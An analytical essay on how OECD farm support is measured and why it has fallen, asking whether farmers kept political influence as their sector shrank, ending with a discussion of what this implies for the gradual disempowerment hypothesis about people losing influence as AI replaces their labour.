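In the wheat example, producer support is $800 million a year. Total support, which also includes food aid and services to farming, is $950 million. Suppose farmers spend $1.3 billion on seed, fuel, fertiliser and other inputs to grow their $2.5 billion crop. The remaining $1.2 billion is agricultural value added, which is farming's contribution to GDP. Suppose also that 100,000 people work on farms and that GDP is $60 billion.

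| Measure | At the start | If GDP doubles and farming does not grow | If half the farm workers leave and output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer support ÷ gross farm receipts | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Producer support ÷ farm workers | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Total support ÷ GDP | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Total support ÷ agricultural value added | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Comparisons of support per worker over time also need an adjustment for inflation. An identity connects the two measures that use total support:

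Total support / GDP = (total support / agricultural value added) × (agricultural value added / GDP)

Support starts at 79% × 2% = 1.6% of GDP. If GDP doubles while farming's value added stays the same, that value added falls to 1% of GDP and support halves as a share of GDP, even though the government has not cut it.

A drawback of using value added as a yardstick is that it includes price support, because national accounts value crops at domestic prices. If the government abolished the wheat tariff, total support would fall by more than half, to $450 million. Value added would also fall, to $700 million, so the ratio of support to value added would drop only from 79% to 64%.

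### The OECD as a whole

All four measures have fallen since the late 1980s.

| | 1986–88 | 2000–02 | 2022–24 | Change since 1986–88 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer support as a share of gross farm receipts (%) | 35.2 | 28.3 | 13.2 | −63 |
| Producer support per farm worker (2023 US dollars) | 13,300 | 9,600 | 7,900 | −41 |
| Total support as a share of GDP (%) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.53 | −76 |
| Total support as a share of agricultural value added (%) | 79 | 60 | 37 | −53 |

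The figures per worker are adjusted for inflation with the American consumer price index, which was 2.7 times as high in 2022–24 as in 1986–88 and 1.7 times as high as in 2000–02. The numbers of workers are approximate and come from national labour statistics. About 46 million people worked in farming, forestry and fishing in 1986–88 in the 31 countries the OECD average covers for those years. Today's member countries had about 39 million such workers in 2000–02 and 28 million in 2024. Without the adjustment for inflation, support per worker rose by more than half, from about USD 5,000 to USD 7,900.

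The GDP share for 1986–88 comes from the OECD's 2011 edition, as reported by Third World Network, an advocacy group. The same edition put total support at 0.9% of GDP in 2008–10. The latest figure, for 2024, comes from the OECD's *Agriculture and primary sectors*, a chapter on public spending. The 2000–02 figures in the last two rows are estimates.

Total support hardly grew in nominal dollars. It was USD 326 billion a year in 1986–88, according to the OECD's 1999 edition, and USD 349 billion a year in 2020–22, according to a later edition. The economies paying for it grew about fourfold in nominal dollars over the same period.

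Farming's shrinking share of the economy accounts for a little less than half of the fall in support as a percentage of GDP. Farming's share of GDP dropped from 2.8% to about 1.45%. If support had stayed at 79% of value added, this drop alone would have reduced support from 2.2% to about 1.1% of GDP. If farming had kept its share of GDP and only the ratio of support to value added had fallen, support would have come down to about 1.0% of GDP. The recent value added figure includes forestry and fishing, so support is probably somewhat more than 37% of the value added in farming alone.

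The OECD attributes the fall in total support as a share of GDP over the past 20 years mainly to farming's smaller share of the economy, but this does not fit the World Bank's figures for OECD members. Farming made up roughly 1.7% of their GDP in 2004, interpolating between the figures for 1995 and 2009. The decline in farming's share since then would alone have lowered total support only from just over 1% of GDP to about 0.9%. Support fell to 0.53%, so most of the decline came from lower support relative to what farming produces.

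The explanation fits even less well for the 54 countries in the 2025 edition as a group. Their total support fell from 1.1% of GDP in 2000–02 to 0.89% in 2022–24, according to the OECD, and from 29% to 18% of the value of farm production. These figures imply that farm production rose from 3.8% to 4.9% of the countries' combined GDP. Farming has shrunk relative to most individual economies, but countries with large farm sectors, such as China and India, now make up more of that combined GDP. In the emerging economies, total support still exceeds 1.6% of GDP.

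Most of the decline since 2004 in OECD members' farm support as a share of GDP was in price support. Budget spending on farm policy fell only from 0.5% to 0.4% of GDP, so the burden on taxpayers fell much less than the burden on consumers. That spending includes food aid, which rose from 5% of total support in 1986–88 to 21% in 2022–24. Without food aid, total support fell by four-fifths between those periods, from about 2.1% of GDP to 0.42%.

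### Support per farmer in the 1990s

Support per farmer held up or rose in several countries for a period, which the OECD average does not show. In its 1999 edition, the OECD calculated producer support per full-time farmer equivalent. This measure converts part-time work into full-time jobs and counts hired workers and unpaid relatives as well as farmers. The table gives the results in thousands of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

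| | 1986–88 | 1991–93 | 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| United States | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Japan | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Korea | 8 | 19 | 23 |
| Switzerland | 27 | 37 | 34 |
| Norway | 26 | 34 | 32 |
| 24 older OECD members | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| All OECD members | 12 | 14 | 11 |

Adjusted for the rise of about 41% in American consumer prices over the decade, support per farmer doubled in Korea, rose by about a sixth in Japan and a tenth in the European Union, and fell by about two-fifths in the United States. In ecus, EU support per farmer rose from 10,000 to 14,000, roughly in line with European inflation. Yet the %PSE fell in all three economies where support per farmer held or rose, by seven percentage points in the European Union, six in Korea and two in Japan. This was possible because fewer farmers shared the money and each produced more.

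The last two rows move in opposite directions because the 1986–88 average leaves out Mexico, whose many farmers received less than USD 1,000 each in 1996–98. The averages in both rows also leave out Turkey, which had about 8 million farm workers, most of them lightly supported, and the wider average leaves out Poland. These omissions are one reason the averages are much higher than the USD 5,000 per worker calculated above for 1986–88.

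Support per farmer can also change sharply from one year to the next. In the United States it rose from USD 12,000 in 1997 to USD 19,000 in 1998, when crop prices fell and Congress approved emergency payments. Over the same period it fell in Korea from USD 26,000 to USD 16,000, largely because the won lost much of its value.

Differences between countries also depend on whether support is measured per farmer or per hectare. In 1996–98 a Japanese farmer received about 1.6 times as much support as an American one. Per hectare of farmland, Japan provided about 130 times as much as the United States (USD 11,143 against USD 85). The gap per farmer is much smaller because Japanese farms are very small.

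### The European Union, the United States and Japan since 1986

The next table extends the comparison to recent years. It uses producer support throughout, because food aid makes up more than half of total support in the United States and would hide changes in support for farmers. Support per worker is in 2023 dollars, again adjusted with the American consumer price index.

| | Farm workers (million) | Support per worker (2023 US dollars) | Share of gross farm receipts (%) | Share of GDP (%) | Share of agricultural value added (%) |
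|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 1986–88 | 10 | 27,000 | 40 | 2.2 | 65 |
| European Union, 2000–02 | 7 | 19,000 | just under 30 | 0.9 | 50 |
| European Union, 2022–24 | 7.5 | 13,000 | about 17 | 0.5 | 35 |
| United States, 1986–88 | 2.4 | 46,000 | 22 | 0.8 | 50 |
| United States, 2000–02 | 2.3 | 33,000 | just under 20 | 0.4 | 45 |
| United States, 2022–24 | 2.3 | 16,000 | 7 | 0.1 | 15 |
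| Japan, 1986–88 | 4.5 | 32,000 | 63 | 2.1 | 75 |
| Japan, 2000–02 | 2.9 | 26,000 | over 55 | 1.0 | 65 |
| Japan, 2022–24 | 1.9 | 13,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 60 |

These figures are approximate. Support in 1986–88 was about USD 100 billion a year in the European Union, USD 54 billion in Japan and USD 41 billion in the United States. Those totals are derived from the 1999 edition, whose figure for the whole OECD is about 7% higher than the current one. The later totals come from each economy's share of producer support in the 2025 edition. Most worker numbers are rounded from labour surveys and count part-time and full-time workers alike. The American worker number for 1986–88 is derived from the OECD's figure for support per full-time farmer, because a change of definition in 2000 removed about 800,000 people from the American survey's count. Value added includes forestry and fishing, and its column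 is rounded to the nearest five.

Support per worker fell by about two-thirds in the United States, where the number of farm workers hardly changed. It fell by about half in the European Union, partly because the EU grew from 12 members to 27. Farmers in the newer members generally receive less support, and Poland and Romania alone now have around a third of the EU's farm workers. The EU average therefore fell more than support for a typical French or German farmer did.

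Japan's result depends heavily on the deflator. Japanese prices rose only about a fifth between 1986–88 and 2022–24, far less than American prices, and the yen's dollar exchange rate was about the same at the end as at the start. In yen at 2023 prices, support per Japanese farm worker fell only slightly, from about 2.1 million to 1.9 million a year, while more than half of the workers left. This is the better guide to what support is worth in Japan, because farmers there buy most things at Japanese prices. The OECD rounds Japan's share of support to 4%, so the 1.9 million figure could be an eighth too high or too low.

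Japan is also the clearest example of the burden of support falling because farming shrank. Producer support dropped from 2.1% to 0.6% of GDP, but only from about 75% to 60% of agricultural value added. Most of the lower burden came from the decline of farming, forestry and fishing from nearly 3% of Japanese GDP to about 1%. In the United States, by contrast, support fell by about 70% relative to value added, so cuts in support and higher world prices mattered more than the shrinking of the sector.

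### How much of the transfer farmers keep

All of these measures count the money transferred, but farmers gain much less than that. They spend some of the money to grow more and pass some on to landlords in higher rents. Economists call the share that becomes extra income for farm households a policy's transfer efficiency.

The OECD published its main estimates in 2001. Its *Market Effects of Crop Support Measures* ranks policies and finds that the ones that transfer income best also distort trade least. The OECD's *Farm Household Income* (2003) extends that work with a simpler model and shows how many cents of each extra dollar of support go to each recipient.

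| Type of support | Farm households | Non-farming landlords | Input suppliers | Lost through inefficient use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per hectare | 48 | about 45 | a few | a few |
| Payment per tonne | 25 | 14 | 40 | 21 |
| Price support | 24 | 13 | 36 | 27 |
| Input subsidy | 17 | 9 | 49 | 25 |

The 25-cent figure for a payment per tonne comes from this calculation. Suppose a crop is worth $100 million to farmers and the government raises its target price by 1%. In the model, farmers respond by growing 1% more, so their receipts rise by $2 million. They spend 60% of this, or $1.2 million, on purchased inputs. Another 20% goes to land, and farmers collect $200,000 of it because they own half the land. The remaining 20% goes to labour, and farm families collect $300,000 of it because they supply three-quarters of the labour.

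Some of that land and labour would have earned money elsewhere. Family members may, for example, give up hours in an outside job to grow more wheat. After subtracting what they give up, farm families gain about $180,000 on land and $150,000 on labour, or $330,000 in all. Taxpayers spend $1 million on the higher price for the existing crop and $300,000 on the extra output, because the model starts from support worth 30% of the price. Farm families therefore gain about 25% of the $1.3 million that taxpayers spend.

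Price support does slightly worse because it also leads consumers to buy less food. An input subsidy encourages farmers to buy more of the input, and its suppliers collect about half the money. A payment per hectare requires little extra spending, so nearly all of it goes to the landowner.

The estimates vary with the assumptions. If farmers owned all their land, for instance, the same calculation would show them keeping about 40 cents of each dollar paid per tonne. The OECD's 2025 edition, citing the research from 2001, gives about 25% for input subsidies instead of 17%, but still ranks them as the least efficient form of support. The OECD's *A Matrix Approach to Evaluating Policy* (2000), an early version of the research on grain and oilseeds in four economies, reached the same ranking. It tested only changes of up to one percentage point in the %PSE and warned against applying the results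 to large reforms.

With that caution, the estimates show why farmers can lose much less from a reform than the fall in the PSE suggests. In the wheat example, farmers receive $500 million through the tariff and $300 million in payments. If the payments are per hectare, farmers gain 24% of the $500 million and 48% of the $300 million, or $264 million in total. If the government then abolishes the tariff and adds $200 million in payments per hectare, the PSE falls 37.5%, from $800 million to $500 million. Farmers now gain 48% of $500 million, or $240 million, which is only 9% less than before. If the government had added $250 million instead, farmers would have been no worse off, and the PSE would still have fallen 31%.

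Governments across the OECD made this kind of exchange as they moved from price support to payments. A rough calculation applies the table's rates to payments per tonne and for inputs, and treats all other payments as payments per hectare. By this estimate, farm households kept about 26 cents of the average dollar of support in the late 1980s and about 37 cents in 2022–24. Real producer support fell by almost two-thirds, while the gain to farm households fell by just under half. Per farm worker, support fell by 41% and the gain by about 15%.

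These figures probably understate farmers' losses, because the calculation leaves out the cost of meeting the conditions attached to many of the newer payments. The improvement is also hard to repeat. The OECD's *Long Term Trends in Agricultural Policy Impacts* concludes that replacing one land-based payment with another brings relatively little further benefit, and that the largest gains come from reducing price support.

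Payments per hectare also benefit some farmers much more than others. Buyers and tenants expect the payments to continue, so they bid up land prices and rents. Farmers who owned their land when the payments began can sell it for more or let it at a higher rent. Those who buy or rent later pay these higher prices, so they may gain nothing from the support, yet they would lose money if the government withdrew it.

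A payment that does not depend on farming avoids much of this leakage. Under a plan that began in 2021, England is phasing out its unconditional farm payments, which are due to end in 2027. Until then, according to the OECD, recipients can collect the shrinking payments even if they stop farming. They do not need to buy inputs or hold land to qualify, so they should keep nearly all of the money.

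## Lasting influence or delayed decline

Farmers in rich countries have lost most of their economic weight, and support has fallen by almost two-thirds as a share of their receipts. Their shrinking economic weight may have reduced support after a long delay, or the two declines may have separate causes.

### Three readings and what they predict

On the lasting-influence reading, farmers' influence comes from things that do not shrink with the sector, such as strong organisations and public sympathy. Farmers can still get roughly what they could in the 1960s, and support has fallen only where they needed it less or accepted something else instead.

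On the delayed-decline reading, farmers' influence depends on the sector's economic weight but takes decades to adjust, because electoral districts, party loyalties and existing programmes change slowly. Support today would then reflect the farm sector of perhaps thirty years ago and would keep falling.

A third possibility is that support changed mainly because of world prices, trade agreements and pressure on budgets. If so, the record since 1986 provides little evidence about whether farmers kept or lost influence.

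| | Lasting influence | Delayed decline | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing across countries | No link between when farming shrank and when support fell | Support falls first where farming shrank first | Support falls in many countries at once |
| Real support per farmer | Holds steady or rises | Holds up for a time, then falls | Moves with prices and budgets |
| Compensation for cuts | Full and lasting | Smaller with each reform | Depends on trade rules and available money |
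| Lower limit to the fall | Well above zero | Close to zero | None in particular |
| Reversals | Whenever farmers need help | Rare, and smaller each time | Whenever world prices fall or budgets loosen |

### Did support fall first where farming shrank first?

Farmers fell below 10% of workers in the United States 25 years before they did in Japan, but support halved in the two countries at most about ten years apart. If support declined a fixed number of years after farmers' share of workers did, it would have halved about 25 years apart.

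Other countries fit no better, with a delay of about a century in Britain and less than ten years in Korea. New Zealand removed most of its support in the 1980s, when about a tenth of its workers still farmed. In general, the delay was shorter where farming shrank later, as we would expect if events common to many countries determined when support fell. However, there are few independent cases, because Britain, France and Germany shared one farm policy.

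The rise in support before 1986 is a bigger problem for the delayed-decline reading. A delay can explain why support stayed high, but not why the average rate of support in high-income countries rose by half while they lost 44% of their farm workers. In Korea, policy favoured industry over farming when more than half of all workers farmed, and came to favour farmers only as their numbers fell. The reading can hold only if falling numbers help farmers at first and hurt them later.

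### Why fewer farmers can get more support

Anderson and colleagues explain how shrinking can help. When farmers are few, each of them can receive a large sum at little cost to anyone else. Suppose a government gives every farmer $1,000 a year and everyone else shares the bill equally. If farmers make up a fraction *f* of the population:

Cost to each non-farmer = $1,000 × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*)

| Farmers' share of the population (%) | Cost to each non-farmer ($ a year) |
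|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 250 |
| 10 | 111 |
| 5 | 53 |
| 2 | 20 |

Farmers also lose votes as their number falls. As they shrink from 50% to 10% of the population, they lose four-fifths of their votes, while the cost to each non-farmer drops by almost nine-tenths. Below 10%, votes and costs fall at nearly the same rate. By this arithmetic, farmers gain most of the advantage as they go from a majority to a small minority.

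Opposition to farm support weakens further as a country grows richer, because food takes a smaller share of spending. In a poor country, workers spend much of their income on food, and manufacturers resist high food prices because they push up wages. Few people will study farm policy to save $20 a year, whereas a farmer with thousands at stake has good reason to follow it closely. Anderson and colleagues cite models in which, under plausible assumptions, weaker opposition outweighs farmers' lost votes.

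Farmers also have more reason to lobby as their sector declines. Economic growth usually raises incomes faster in industry and services than in farming, so farmers look to government to close the gap. A subsidy in a growing industry attracts new firms that compete away the gains, but few firms enter a declining one, so existing firms keep more of the benefit.

Organising also became easier as roads and communications improved and food processors joined farmers in lobbying. Economists disagree about how much this mattered. Even rich countries still have hundreds of thousands of farmers, and each benefits from a higher wheat price whether or not they pay dues to a farm union.

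These explanations fit the rise in support but imply that it would have kept rising after the 1980s. Anderson and colleagues therefore offer other explanations for the fall, most of them about Europe. The evidence they review suggests that the 1994 trade agreement changed the form of support and may have prevented increases, but did little directly to reduce the total. It had very little effect on American policy. The European Union's enlargement added millions of poorer farmers, which made any given level of support more expensive for everyone else. The move from high prices to payments to farmers also put the cost in the EU budget, where taxpayers could see it.

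Commercial television and newspapers may have had a similar effect by informing large groups who had paid little attention. Alessandro Olper and Johan Swinnen, whom Anderson and colleagues cite, found that such media tend to reduce farm support in rich countries and taxes on farmers in poor ones.

If these explanations are right, farmers did lose some influence after the 1980s, but mainly because the cost of supporting them became easier to see, rather than because of a delayed response to their falling numbers. The same could have happened to a group that was not shrinking.

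### New Zealand and Iceland

Support makes up about 1% or less of farmers' receipts in New Zealand and 52% in Iceland. The size of the farm sector cannot explain the gap, because New Zealand has the larger sector and gives it almost no support. Farming, forestry and fishing employ about 6% of workers in New Zealand and about 4% in Iceland, where many of those workers fish.

Trade explains more, because New Zealand exports most of what its farms produce, so taxpayers would have to fund most support, whereas Iceland can rely on tariffs. In a regression by Anderson and colleagues covering high-income countries from 1955 to 2007, doubling a country's farmland per person is associated with a relative rate of assistance about 21 percentage points lower. The regression uses only income and land, and explains about two-fifths of the variation. It leaves out the number of farmers, so it does not directly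 test the delayed-decline reading.

New Zealand's farmers also lost less than the fall in support suggests. For most of the twentieth century the country protected manufacturing far more than farming, which raised the price of the goods farmers bought. From the 1980s it cut both kinds of protection, so farmers lost subsidies but paid less for machinery and supplies.

Electoral systems seem to matter less. In theory, farmers in rich countries should do better where each district elects one member, because they can decide the result in rural seats. But New Zealand had such a system when it abolished most support, whereas Iceland, Norway and Switzerland use proportional representation. Norway and Iceland give rural areas more seats per person, however, which may partly make up for the lack of single-member districts.

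In *The Politics of Abundance*, a study of Argentina and Brazil, Richardson (2012) argues that how well farmers organise can matter more than how much they produce. Soybean exports from each country roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2008, to about $17 billion a year. Argentina's government responded by repeatedly raising its export taxes. In Brazil, farmers built a strong national lobby and became net recipients of subsidies.

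Richardson traces the difference to the market for land. Argentine growers could easily rent fields and hire machinery for a season, so they spread their risks through business deals and let their political associations decay. Brazilian growers had more money tied up in land and equipment, which gave them a stronger reason to seek protection through politics. When Argentine farmers finally blocked roads for four months in 2008, the Senate rejected the latest tax increase, but export taxes stayed historically high. The comparison covers only two countries, and Argentina's government also urgently needed revenue after its 2001 default. Still, the comparison shows that farmers can be economically important but politically weak.

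### Support per farmer and compensation for cuts

In Europe and Japan, real support per farmer held up or rose until the late 1990s and then fell in dollar terms, as the delayed-decline reading predicts. But Japan's decline is slight in yen, and part of Europe's came from EU enlargement.

*Strength Without Numbers* (Ciciora 2019), a Berkeley dissertation based on more than a hundred interviews with officials, politicians and farm leaders, reaches a different conclusion about Europe. It finds that the average EU payment per farmer stayed at about €5,000 a year, after inflation, from 2002 to the mid-2010s, although twelve mostly poorer countries joined in that period. In France and the Netherlands the average rose. These figures count only payments from the EU budget and leave out price support, which farmers defended much less successfully and which accounts for most of what they lost.

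Ciciora attributes their success to four sources of power:

- **Organisation.** The main farm union represents more than half of farmers in France and about three-quarters in Britain, with branches that lobby local as well as national politicians.
- **Control of policymaking.** Farm ministries and farm groups settle most questions among themselves, and governments rely on the groups for expertise and help in running programmes.
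- **Public sympathy.** In a 2014 survey, only 13% of people in the EU said it spent too much on farming, while 71% said it spent the right amount or too little.
- **The nature of farming.** Lobbyists can present small farms as national heritage and large ones as successful exporters.

The dissertation compares four reforms of the EU's farm policy. In 1992 and 2003, trade talks brought in ministers and business groups from outside farming, and the EU changed how it paid farmers. In 1999 and 2013, outside pressure was weaker, and governments weakened or dropped most of the proposals. In 2013, for example, the European Commission wanted to cap payments at €300,000 per farm and to cut those above €150,000 by between 20% and 70%. Governments rejected the cap and settled for a 5% cut. They also exempted 88% of farmers from new environmental rules. According to Ciciora, spending rose after all four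 reforms.

The 1999 reform does not fit this pattern well. The EU designed it partly to prepare for the entry of Eastern European countries, and it cut the guaranteed cereal price by another 15%. With only four reforms to compare, one doubtful case weakens the argument that outside pressure makes the difference.

Compensation for the EU's price cuts became less generous after 1992, though not steadily, and inflation reduced the real value of the payments. This partly supports the delayed-decline reading, but a group with little influence might have received no compensation at all.

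Ciciora compares farm spending with pensions to show how unusual this protection was. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain all raised retirement ages around the time of the 2008 financial crisis or soon after. Between 2012 and 2015, national spending on farming, forestry and fishing rose by 16% in France and 2% in Germany after inflation, although it fell by 12% in Britain. The comparison probably exaggerates farmers' influence, because pensions cost far more than farming, so a government short of money can save more by cutting them.

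### Lower limits, reversals and the recent upturn

Some support has stopped falling as a share of receipts. In OECD countries, payments made up about the same share of receipts in 2022–24 as in the late 1980s, and three-year averages of American support have stayed between 7% and 9% since 2008–10. New Zealand shows that support can be much lower in a rich country. The OECD average fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year after 2010–12, and at that rate would take more than thirty years to reach zero. For much of that time, a slow decline would be hard to tell from a levelling-off.

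Reversals are clearer evidence against the delayed-decline reading. Direct government payments to American farmers reached about $23 billion in 2000, after a collapse in crop prices led Congress to abandon its planned cuts, and about $46 billion in 2020, when the government was compensating farmers for the pandemic and a trade war with China. Adjusted for inflation, the 2020 payments were about a third higher than those in 2000, although under the delayed-decline reading farmers' influence should have declined for another twenty years by then. The other-causes reading also predicts rescues when prices fall, but it does not explain why Congress rescued farmers in particular.

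The upturn since 2023 is weaker evidence of lasting influence, because much of the new money in OECD countries is one-off disaster aid and the three-year average has not risen. A long decline could include such a pause. The American increase fits less well with a long decline, since Congress raised guaranteed crop prices until 2031 even though fewer than 2% of American workers farm. If support in OECD countries stayed above its 2022–24 level for several years without a fall in world prices, the delayed-decline reading would be hard to defend.

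Farm support in China is rising as workers leave farming, which also happened earlier in Japan and Korea. China's part in the upturn is weak evidence about whether support in richer countries is in a late decline.

The new support has gone more to farmers than to the long-term development of farming. The OECD reports that research and other public services are receiving a falling share of total support. It estimates that public investment in agricultural knowledge and innovation, relative to farm production, is barely more than half what it was 25 years ago. This pattern would be expected if governments were responding to pressure from farmers, who notice a payment sooner than a better crop variety.

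### Predictions that farmers would lose their hold

Observers have predicted the end of farmers' influence for more than half a century. In a 1968 book excerpted by the magazine Resources, the economist Marion Clawson noted that American farm areas and small towns had lost about a dozen seats in Congress in 1962. The Supreme Court had since required electoral districts with equal populations, and these areas would lose more seats after the next census.

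Clawson also saw how farmers might keep their political influence. Rural members of Congress traded votes with urban members who wanted support for their own programmes, and the farm law of 1965 depended on urban votes. Clawson worried that urban liberals might become numerous enough not to need these bargains, but noted that defending an existing programme is easier than creating a new one.

The bargain survived. In 1973 Congress put food aid for poor households into the farm bill, which gave urban members a lasting reason to vote for it. American farm support fell in the 1970s, when world food prices were high, but peaked in 1986.

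In August 2018 the risk-analysis company RANE again argued that the American farm lobby was losing its influence. It pointed out that agribusiness's share of lobbying spending was shrinking and that farm groups had failed to get an easier visa system for foreign workers. Food aid had grown to 80% of farm bill spending, and the bill that passed in 2014 had failed its first vote. The government had just offered farmers $12 billion to offset the effects of its trade war, but RANE predicted that longer-term aid would be harder to obtain.

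The government announced up to $16 billion more the next year, and large payments followed in 2020 and 2025. RANE was wrong about the payments but had a stronger case on trade policy. Farmers obtained compensation, but they could not prevent the tariffs that led China to stop buying much of their crop.

The growing share of food aid is poor evidence of decline. Spending on it had risen sharply because more households qualified during and after the 2008 recession, which had little to do with Congress's willingness to help farmers.

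### Why support is a poor measure of influence

Neither of the first two readings passes every test, and the most plausible account combines parts of all three. World prices, trade talks and more visible costs largely determined when support fell, while farmers' influence helped determine how much they received in exchange. But this account uses support to gauge influence, and either can change without the other.

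Farmers can keep the power to block policies even as government support for them falls. New Zealand's farmers receive almost no support, but farming produces about half of the country's greenhouse gas emissions and no government has made farmers pay for them. In 2024 the government dropped a plan to bring farming into its emissions trading scheme. The same year, after farmers blocked roads across Europe, the European Commission withdrew a proposal to halve pesticide use and the EU loosened the environmental conditions attached to farm payments. None of these decisions raises the producer support estimate, although the last one makes existing payments worth more to farmers.

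Ciciora describes a similar victory in France, where the government planned a tax on heavy lorries that it expected to raise more than €1 billion a year. In 2013 farmers and other protesters destroyed the scanners meant to collect it. The government suspended the tax, then proposed a smaller version that exempted lorries carrying farm goods. By contrast, a rise in the retirement age had gone ahead three years earlier despite protests by nearly three million people. Farmers were not the only opponents of the lorry tax, so its suspension cannot be attributed to them alone.

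Influence is even harder to see when it keeps a proposal from being discussed. In the 1980s, Japanese farm cooperatives boycotted companies whose executives sat on committees calling for farm reform. The boycotts ended only after the executives apologised and left the committees. In the trade talks that began in 1986, the United States proposed ending all trade-distorting farm support within ten years. American farm groups expected Europe and Japan to refuse. Some backed the proposal and opposed any compromise because they hoped a deadlock would protect their own subsidies.

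Election results can also overstate a lobby's influence. Japan's farm cooperatives endorsed 177 candidates before the 2012 election, and 173 won. Most belonged to the Liberal Democratic Party, which won by a landslide, so the cooperatives may simply have picked likely winners. A few months later, the new government joined the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade talks despite the cooperatives' strong opposition.

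Farmers may also need less help than they once did. In the United States, the typical farm household now earns more than the typical household overall, partly because many people in farm families also work off the farm. If support was meant to close an income gap, it could shrink as the gap closed without farmers losing influence.

Support can also last without much pressure from farmers. Few of the Europeans surveyed in 2014 thought the EU spent too much on farming. Ciciora counts this public sympathy as a source of farmers' power because farmers' organisations work to maintain it. But if voters would support farmers anyway, governments are following public opinion rather than farmers' pressure.

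Other programmes survive because few people notice them. Congress began subsidising wool in 1954, partly because the army needed it for uniforms. Wool came off the list of strategic materials in 1960, but the payments continued until the mid-1990s. Landowners, suppliers and food processors also benefit from farm support and help farmers defend it.

### What data would separate the readings

The most useful evidence would be a record of what farm organisations asked for and what they got. Researchers would need to choose the issues before knowing the outcomes, and include issues on which other groups opposed farmers, such as pesticide rules, water rights and tariffs on industrial goods. If farmers' success rate had stayed the same since the 1960s, that would favour the lasting-influence reading. If it had fallen decades after farming shrank, and fallen earlier in countries where farming shrank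 earlier, that would favour the delayed-decline reading.

A second set of data would separate changes in policy from changes in prices. For each country, researchers could calculate what support would have been each year under that year's laws if world prices and exchange rates had stayed constant. They would also need to estimate the value of exemptions and mandates that the OECD leaves out. If this adjusted measure hardly moved, other causes would explain most of the recorded decline.

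Neither approach would show whether farmers' numbers were the cause. To test that, researchers could study cases where farmers' voting power changed suddenly while prices and farming stayed much the same. The American redistricting of the 1960s is a good candidate. In several states, the first election afterward replaced at least half of the legislature. If farmers' influence depends on their voting power, the states where farm districts lost the most seats should have cut their own farm spending and tax breaks the most.

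Britain's departure from the EU is a more recent test, because British farmers no longer benefit from a policy made jointly with countries where farming matters more. British support is now 4.4 percentage points of receipts below the EU's, according to FarmingUK. Lower support once Britain set its own policy is consistent with the delayed-decline reading, but British governments had argued for lower European farm support for decades before leaving. A fair test would compare the change in British support with what farmers and their opponents asked for.

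## What the farm record can show about people losing influence to AI

According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, governments look after people partly because they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could therefore lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power. AI would only have to take over the work that these institutions now need people to do.

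### The argument, step by step

Applied to governments, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments depend on them for work, taxes, military service and everyday cooperation.
2. AI could replace people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to make the change, because those that refuse will fall behind.
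4. Governments that depend less on people will have less reason to serve them, and voting and protest will lose much of their force.

The evidence for the first step is mostly historical. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and they may refuse orders. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, said in an interview recorded in August 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. He gave the example of Prussia, which he said began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants. The elite would have preferred less capable subjects, he said, but could not risk losing wars.

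Farming shows that being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Korea favoured industry when most of its workers farmed, and India still holds farm prices down. Borretti suggests in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that this is because power requires coordination as well as leverage. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, illiterate and scattered, so they could not use the leverage this gave them. A government's dependence on people may limit how badly it treats them, but they have to organise to get more than that.

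The second step sets AI apart from earlier machines, which took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, leaving people free to move to other tasks. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), technology that could replace people in every kind of work. Governments could then tax AI profits instead of wages, and automated police and armies would need few people who might refuse an order.

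Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Farm support is a smaller version of the same remedy, since it gives farmers money that the market would not.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even get richer, but control a shrinking share of the economy and its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Farmers' experience is closer to the first, because American farm households prospered while farming became a small part of the economy. Since farmers in rich countries never came close to absolute disempowerment, their history cannot show what would prevent it.

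### The objection from farm support

Farm support suggests an objection to this argument, although no writer on AI appears to have made it:

1. Farmers in rich countries lost most of their economic weight.
2. They kept large transfers from the rest of society.
3. Governments would not have kept paying if farmers had lost their political influence.
4. A group can therefore keep its influence after losing its economic weight.
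5. People in general could do the same if AI replaced their labour.

Borretti's example of retired people comes closest. Baby boomers often have no jobs, yet Borretti calls them the most powerful group in every Western country, because the people with jobs and weapons do not want chaos. Borretti thinks similar inertia is the most likely reason that powerful AI might not disempower people.

Farmers are in one way a better comparison than pensioners for people losing influence to AI. Most workers expect to draw a pension one day, so they have a selfish reason to protect pensions, but few expect to become farmers.

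### Did farmers lose their weight and keep their transfers?

Farmers lost economic weight, but a country can still depend on a small group. Borretti points out that services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in other sectors can paralyse the country. Farmers might have kept this kind of leverage because everyone has to eat.

But trade had removed much of that leverage. Norway, for example, could have replaced much of its heavily supported farming with cheaper imports but chose not to. Norwegian farmers were in a similar position to workers whom a machine could undercut, and their government protected them for decades. The comparison is imperfect because governments also worry about food supplies in wartime, which gives farmers some leverage that workers in other industries lack.

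Farmers kept a good deal of money, but the real value of their support has fallen far, so the claim that they kept large transfers is only partly true. After the costs of collecting the support, farm households in OECD countries gain perhaps USD 80 billion a year, or USD 2,900 per farm worker.

### Receiving money and steering institutions

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Farm support is evidence about farmers' resources, but much weaker evidence about whether they can change what governments do.

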